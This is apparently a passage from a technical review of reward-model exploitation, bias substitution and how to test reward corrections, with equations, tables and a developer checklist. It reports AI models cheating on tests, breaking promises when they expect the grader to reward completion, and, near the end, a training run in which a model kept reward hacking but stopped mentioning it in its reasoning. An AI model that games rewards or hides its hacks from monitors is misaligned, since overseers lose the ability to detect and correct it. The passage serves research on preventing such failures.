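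The early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time after reading that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% of the time after reading that it rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. Since the copies differed only in the documents they read, the documents must have caused the difference. The trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and neither checkpoint is the model OpenAI released.

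In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. This increase and the transfer between domains that Beigi and colleagues measured are both reasons to prevent exploitation during training instead of repairing the score later.

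Hardening could have less effect on a policy that searches for the grader's errors than on one that finds them by chance. If the policy predicts a hardened grader correctly, it behaves well wherever that grader is accurate and earns the same reward as a policy that pursues the designers' aims, so training has no bad behaviour to penalise. The two policies behave differently where the grader still has errors or where there is no grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that correcting bad behaviour may only teach a model what gets rewarded in that setting.

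### Errors that only one approach catches

An adversarial search doesn't need a list of suspected features, so it finds errors that nobody would have thought to list, such as a leading reward model favouring missing punctuation or a repeated prompt. It also finds combinations that testing one feature at a time would probably miss, such as gibberish that raises the score only in the middle of a long text.

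Causal correction is better at catching errors that all the available reward models share. Every member of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles favoured lists, so disagreement among them could not reveal this bias. A developer who suspected it could have rewritten lists as paragraphs with the same content and seen the scores fall. This test works before any policy has exploited the feature, and also works for mild preferences that no attack would single out.

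The pairs that Adv-RM adds to the training data are also not counterfactual pairs, because an unpunctuated answer from the attacker may differ from the reference policy's answer in length, vocabulary and accuracy too. The new reward model could learn to penalise any of these differences. Developers could combine the two approaches by reading the attacker's successes, identifying a feature they seem to share, such as missing punctuation, and changing only that feature in a set of good answers. If the scores rise, each edited answer can be paired with its original, giving training pairs that differ only in that feature. This works only if someone can see what the successful attacks have in common, which is easy with missing punctuation and much harder with a subtly wrong argument.

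## Checking whether a correction removed the exploitation or moved it

Developers usually test a corrected or hardened reward model on a fixed set of comparisons. Better results on such a test, like Crome's gains on RewardBench, do not show that a policy trained with the model will write better answers. The policy may exploit a different feature instead, a failure known as bias substitution.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

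Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how closely a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench tracks the quality of the policy it trains. They fine-tuned ten reward models from one 8-billion-parameter language model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each of the ten took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as imperfect scores. For each of the 90 pairs, they computed

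$$\frac{J^*(\pi) - J^*(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $J^*$ is a policy's average gold score, $\pi$ is the policy optimised for the imperfect score, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised directly for the gold score. A ratio of 1 means that the imperfect score cost nothing, and a negative ratio means that it made the policy worse than before.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 with best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, though "moderate" seems fairer. More seriously, reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality. With PPO, picking the most accurate reward model was about as good as always getting the second-best policy.

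These reward models differed only in random label errors. If they all favored long answers, the gold model did too, and the experiment would count longer answers as an improvement. The experiment therefore cannot show how well accuracy works as a guide when a score systematically favors something the designers don't.

Taking the test answers from the model that was going to be optimised did not reliably help. The correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the test answers mattered more. The most informative comparisons were between middling and poor answers for best-of-n, and between very good and middling answers for PPO. This is probably because PPO moves the policy further towards high-scoring answers.

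Lamparth, Fein and colleagues collect more examples in *Reward Bias Substitution*. In one, Ivison and colleagues trained policies on four reward models. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score, 79.8, produced the policy with the lowest average result, and one that scored 73.6 produced the best. The averages differed by only 1.2 points and came from single runs, so this is weak evidence. *RewardBench 2*, which introduces a newer benchmark, found that a reward model with a high score can still give poor results with PPO if the policy comes from a different base model.

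A reward model can also improve with little change in its accuracy. When Shen and colleagues retrained a reward model, its accuracy changed by at most one point, but people found the resulting policy useful 57.8% of the time, up from 50.9%. Bukharin and colleagues' adversarial training also helped policies while barely changing accuracy.

### What a correction can do to a policy

Lamparth and colleagues define a correction by its effect on the audit distribution, the fixed set of outputs used to test the score. Let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ be measurable features such as length and stated confidence. Least squares splits the score on these outputs into a weighted sum of the features and a remainder:

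$$r = g_1\phi_1 + \dots + g_K\phi_K + \text{remainder}$$

The weight $g_i$ is the score's reliance on feature $i$. A single-feature correction is any change to the score that brings $g_i$ closer to zero. The simplest one subtracts the feature's whole contribution:

$$r' = r - g_i\,\phi_i$$

This correction sets the reliance on feature $i$ to exactly zero on the audit distribution and leaves the other weights unchanged. If the developer then tests the score for that feature on the same outputs, the score is certain to pass, whatever a policy trained on $r'$ later does.

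Finding out what the correction did requires comparing two policies trained with the same penalty strength $\beta$, one on $r$ and the other on $r'$. Lamparth and colleagues sort the outcomes by how the average true value changed and whether the policy's use of any other spurious feature changed.

| Average true value | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
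| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A change in either direction counts, so "substitution" includes cases where the policy uses less of the other feature, although the name suggests more.

A penalty on one feature can easily change others. If a developer subtracts $\lambda$ points per unit of length $L$, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp((r-\lambda L)/\beta)$. The average of any other feature $\phi$ then responds to the penalty according to

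$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\phi] = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_\pi(\phi, L)}{\beta}$$

The covariance rule from Gans's example also applies to penalties. A stronger length penalty increases every feature that correlates with short answers in the policy's own writing. Hedging adds words, so a length penalty can make a policy sound more confident even if confidence doesn't affect the reward model's score.

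Flattery may behave the same way. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjustment for model and prompt. By the covariance rule, a length penalty would push these models towards endorsement. But when the models had to give a separate yes-or-no verdict, the verdict was not reliably linked to length.

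### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for substitution in real training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. They subtracted $\lambda$ points from the score for every 100 tokens, and did four runs at each of three values of $\lambda$: 0, 4 and 8.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
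|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, so the policy had probably not lost much of its knowledge. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their pre-training levels, which indicates that the penalty caused the damage. The policy was not significantly more likely to give in when a user disagreed, despite the link between brevity and endorsement in the Reddit answers.

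A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called this correction a success. The mechanism is less clear from the experiment. Lamparth and colleagues describe the policy as shifting from length to confidence because reward models give confident answers higher scores. But the penalty by itself favours dropping hedges, and shorter answers may also leave less room to work something out. Repeating the runs with a reward model that ignores confidence would help separate these explanations.

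The penalty may also have been the wrong strength, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ themselves instead of estimating how much the reward model relied on length. Fein and colleagues had found that a Skywork reward model of the same size already tended to score wordy correct answers too low, so the penalty may have added a bias against long answers instead of removing a bias towards them. That would be just as bad for a developer who applies a standard length penalty without checking.

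### Why tests on fixed outputs cannot settle the question

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark computed only on the audit distribution can reliably distinguish among success, substitution and overcorrection, even if it includes the true value of every answer.

A simple example is enough for the proof. Suppose answers have three features, length $L$, confidence $C$ and substance $S$, and true value equals substance. The score is $r = L + C + S$. On the audit distribution, the features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score's reliance on length is therefore 1, and the correction produces $r' = C + S$.

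Now let developers use these two scores with four different reference policies. Under each of them the features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and confidence is unrelated to substance, but length correlates differently with the other two. With $\beta = 1$, removing length from the score changes the average of each other feature by minus its correlation with length:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with substance | Change in confidence | Change in true value | Outcome |
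|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The audit outputs, the scores and the true values are the same in all four rows. Any benchmark computed from them, including accuracy, win rate and the correlation with length, must therefore give the same result each time. The outcome depends on the reference policy, about which the benchmark contains no information. (In the published proof, length and confidence are positively correlated in the two middle cases, so confidence falls. The table reverses that sign to show a policy becoming more confident, and the argument is otherwise unchanged.)

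In the third row, true value falls because the old preference for length had been helping, since this reference policy's longer answers tend to have more substance. The extra confidence does not cause the drop. A verdict of harmful substitution means only that quality fell and another feature changed, and does not imply that the change caused the fall.

The theorem shows that a benchmark can be misleading, but not how often. It also applies only when the audit distribution differs from the reference policy's outputs, which is normal for public benchmarks. If the audit outputs come from the reference policy and $\beta$ is known, a developer can weight each one by $\exp(r'/\beta)$ to estimate what the optimised policy would do. This works only while the optimisation is light. In Gans's example with $\beta = 0.005$, where the chi-squared divergence was 23, 1,000 reweighted answers would carry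 about as much information as 42 answers sampled directly from the optimised policy.

Many benchmarks also miss changes in the scale of a score, because they use only the ranking of answers. Halving every score changes no ranking, but it has the same effect on the optimal policy as doubling $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.2$, a two-point lead multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000 before halving and by about 150 after. Corrections usually change the scale of a score. In the example with three features, removing length reduces the standard deviation of the score on the audit distribution from 1.73 to 1.41. A corrected score can therefore seem to reduce exploitation merely because it makes the policy optimise less hard.

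The choice of audit outputs can also change the correction itself. In another example from Lamparth and colleagues, a score falls with length among very short answers and rises with it among longer ones. If the developer fits the correction to typical answers, the estimated reliance on length is 1.0, so the correction penalises length and lowers the policy's true value by 0.10. If the developer fits it to unusually short answers, the estimate is −1.4, so the correction rewards length and raises true value by 0.14, because longer answers tend to be better in this example.

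### Measuring the change on the policy's own outputs

A companion theorem shows that developers can always identify the outcome if they have outputs from both trained policies, the true value of those outputs, and a list of the spurious features to check. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since the changes in true value and in other features define the outcomes. In practice, the theorem is useful for specifying what to measure. It also applies to methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model to test, because it needs only the policies before and after the correction.

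Averages never stay exactly the same in real data, so by default Lamparth and colleagues treat a change as zero if it is within sampling error, usually about two standard errors. This rule makes it easier to call a feature unchanged when there is less data. Suppose stated confidence has a standard deviation of 0.2. A rise from 0.80 to 0.84 would count as no change with 100 answers per policy, but as a clear change with 1,000. It is safer to decide beforehand how much change is acceptable, and to call a feature unchanged only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that limit.

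Checking many features makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tests ten independent features at the usual 5% level and none has changed, there is still about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. Lamparth and colleagues accept these false alarms because they would rather investigate a harmless change than miss a real substitution.

### Two published corrections and a survey of thirty

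Lamparth and colleagues retested two existing corrections on five reward models, using best-of-n sampling. Huang and colleagues' 2025 correction fits a smooth curve to the relationship between score and length, then subtracts that curve from the score. Fein and colleagues' correction finds a direction in the reward model's internal activations that tracks a feature, then removes that direction.

The first correction looked excellent when answers to different prompts were pooled. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy is optimised to find the best answer to one prompt at a time. Within prompts, the four newer reward models all favoured shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On school mathematics problems, all five reward models favoured longer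 answers after the correction, and for the four newer ones the correlation was again stronger than before.

Subtracting the overall length trend from a reward model's scores can introduce a length bias where there was none. Suppose that a reward model ignores length within each prompt. It gives 0 to two answers of 50 and 150 words to one prompt, and 2 to two answers of 250 and 350 words to another. A straight line fitted to the four points rises by 0.8 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line removes the overall correlation between length and score, but the longer answer to each prompt now scores 0.8 points less than the shorter one.

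Fein and colleagues' correction had mixed effects on quality. The length-adjusted win rate fell in two cases and rose in two others, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points in one case. Two of the declines were larger than sampling error could explain. The correction still improved the results for four of the five reward models.

The survey covers 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, either in the original results or in the new tests. Another twelve reported that the trained policy improved but did not report how a stated list of other features changed. The remaining thirteen did not measure the change in the policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, although hedging is one of the first things a length penalty is likely to remove.

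Lamparth and colleagues conclude that none of these works provides enough evidence to certify success. That standard is demanding, and many of the methods may have worked. The twelve that reported better policies have the strongest evidence, but that evidence depends on the judge. If a policy has become more confident and the judge scores confident answers higher, harmful substitution will look like an improvement.

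### A penalty that made a model stop mentioning its shortcuts

A similar problem arises when developers penalise a sign of bad behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) briefly analyses what happens when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, and Cheng (2026) quotes the figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes Google's approach to safety for the model.

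Google examined a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward penalised reward hacking that was visible in the model's reasoning. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

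If the number of hacks rose in line with those features, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about 10%. A developer who searched the model's reasoning for suspicious terms would have seen a large apparent improvement. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model to leave hacks unmentioned.

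The theorems do not directly cover this case, because it did not involve correcting a reward model's bias toward a surface feature. But the developer makes the same mistake of measuring success by the quantity that training has just optimized. Only checking the solutions themselves could show that the hacking had continued.

### A checklist for testing a correction

Lamparth and colleagues turn their results into recommendations for anyone who claims to have corrected a reward model. In the order a developer would carry them out, the main ones are:

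1. Optimise a policy against the corrected score. Train a second policy on the original score from the same starting point and with the same settings, so that any difference is due to the correction. Best-of-n sampling is a cheaper substitute, but it may not search hard enough to find the new weakness.
2. Repeat the comparison with a second reference policy from a different model family. The four-row example shows that one correction can succeed with one policy and do harm with another.
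3. Measure features that the correction did not target, using the outputs of the trained policies. The list should include at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and preferably formatting and hedging too.
4. Obtain fresh judgements of the true value of those outputs. The judges should be independent of the score, because a judge with the same tastes will approve of whatever the score rewards.
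5. Report the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of outputs before and after the correction. If it has changed, rescale the corrected score and train again, to find out how much of the result came from weaker or stronger optimisation.

Before the first step, a developer can use the covariance rule to choose which features to watch. They can sample answers from the policy trained on the original score and correlate each candidate feature with the one the correction will penalise. Features with strong negative correlations are the most likely to rise. The prediction is exact only for a small penalty, because the correlations shift as the policy changes.

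If true value falls, the next thing to try is a weaker correction. The developer subtracts only a fraction $c$ of the feature's contribution,

$$r_c = r - c\,g_i\,\phi_i, \qquad 0 < c < 1$$

and trains a policy for several values of $c$. If some value gives a better policy than the original score does, the full correction was simply too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality, and the developer needs a correction that separates its useful part from its useless part.

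If neither true value nor any listed feature changes, the KL divergence between the two policies shows whether the correction did anything. A divergence above zero means the policy changed in some way that the developer did not measure.

A correction that covers several features still needs these tests. A score that doesn't depend on length, confidence or flattery on the audit distribution can still reward all three in a trained policy's outputs. Joint corrections can also remove useful information when the features are related. For example, if longer answers are less flattering because they explain both sides of a conflict, subtracting everything that correlates with length and flattery may also remove credit for the explanation.

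### What the checklist can still miss

Like tests with counterfactual pairs, the checklist covers only the features the developer listed. The policy may have started to exploit something else, such as invented citations or a reassuring tone. Adversarial searches like Bukharin and colleagues' can suggest features to add, as can programs that look for biases automatically. The developer still has to measure each of these on the trained policy's outputs, because the policy may not exploit a bias that shows up on a fixed test set, and may exploit one that does not.

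Averages can also hide a change. Suppose a policy used to state 90% confidence on easy questions and 70% on hard ones, and now does the opposite. If the two kinds are equally common, its average confidence is still 80%. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that averages can miss such changes, but argue that most known biases in length, confidence and sycophancy do affect the average. In their experiment, comparing the confidence of correct and wrong answers gave information that the average could not.

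Collecting trustworthy judgements of true value takes the most resources. A developer needs about 4,400 judged answers per policy to detect a three-point fall in accuracy from around 50%, with the usual 5% rate of false alarms and an 80% chance of success. Training a policy for each combination of two scores and two reference policies gives four policies, which together need more than 17,000 judgements. Detecting a fall as large as the one on TriviaQA would take only about 170 judgements per policy, so a small test can rule out a fall that large but not a modest one.

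For tasks that no program can check, developers rely on human labellers, who may share the bias the correction was meant to remove. If labellers prefer flattering answers, they will rate a policy lower after a successful correction for flattery, and the correction will look like overcorrection under the checklist. Evidence from outside the ratings would avoid this problem, but it takes longer to collect and is harder to attribute to a single answer.

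Test results also go out of date. Developers often correct one bias, train a new policy, then notice and correct another. Each round changes both the score and the reference policy, so a correction that passed in the first round may fail in the third. Repeating every test each round would multiply the number of labels needed, so a developer with a limited labeling budget may have to make fewer corrections in order to check each one properly.
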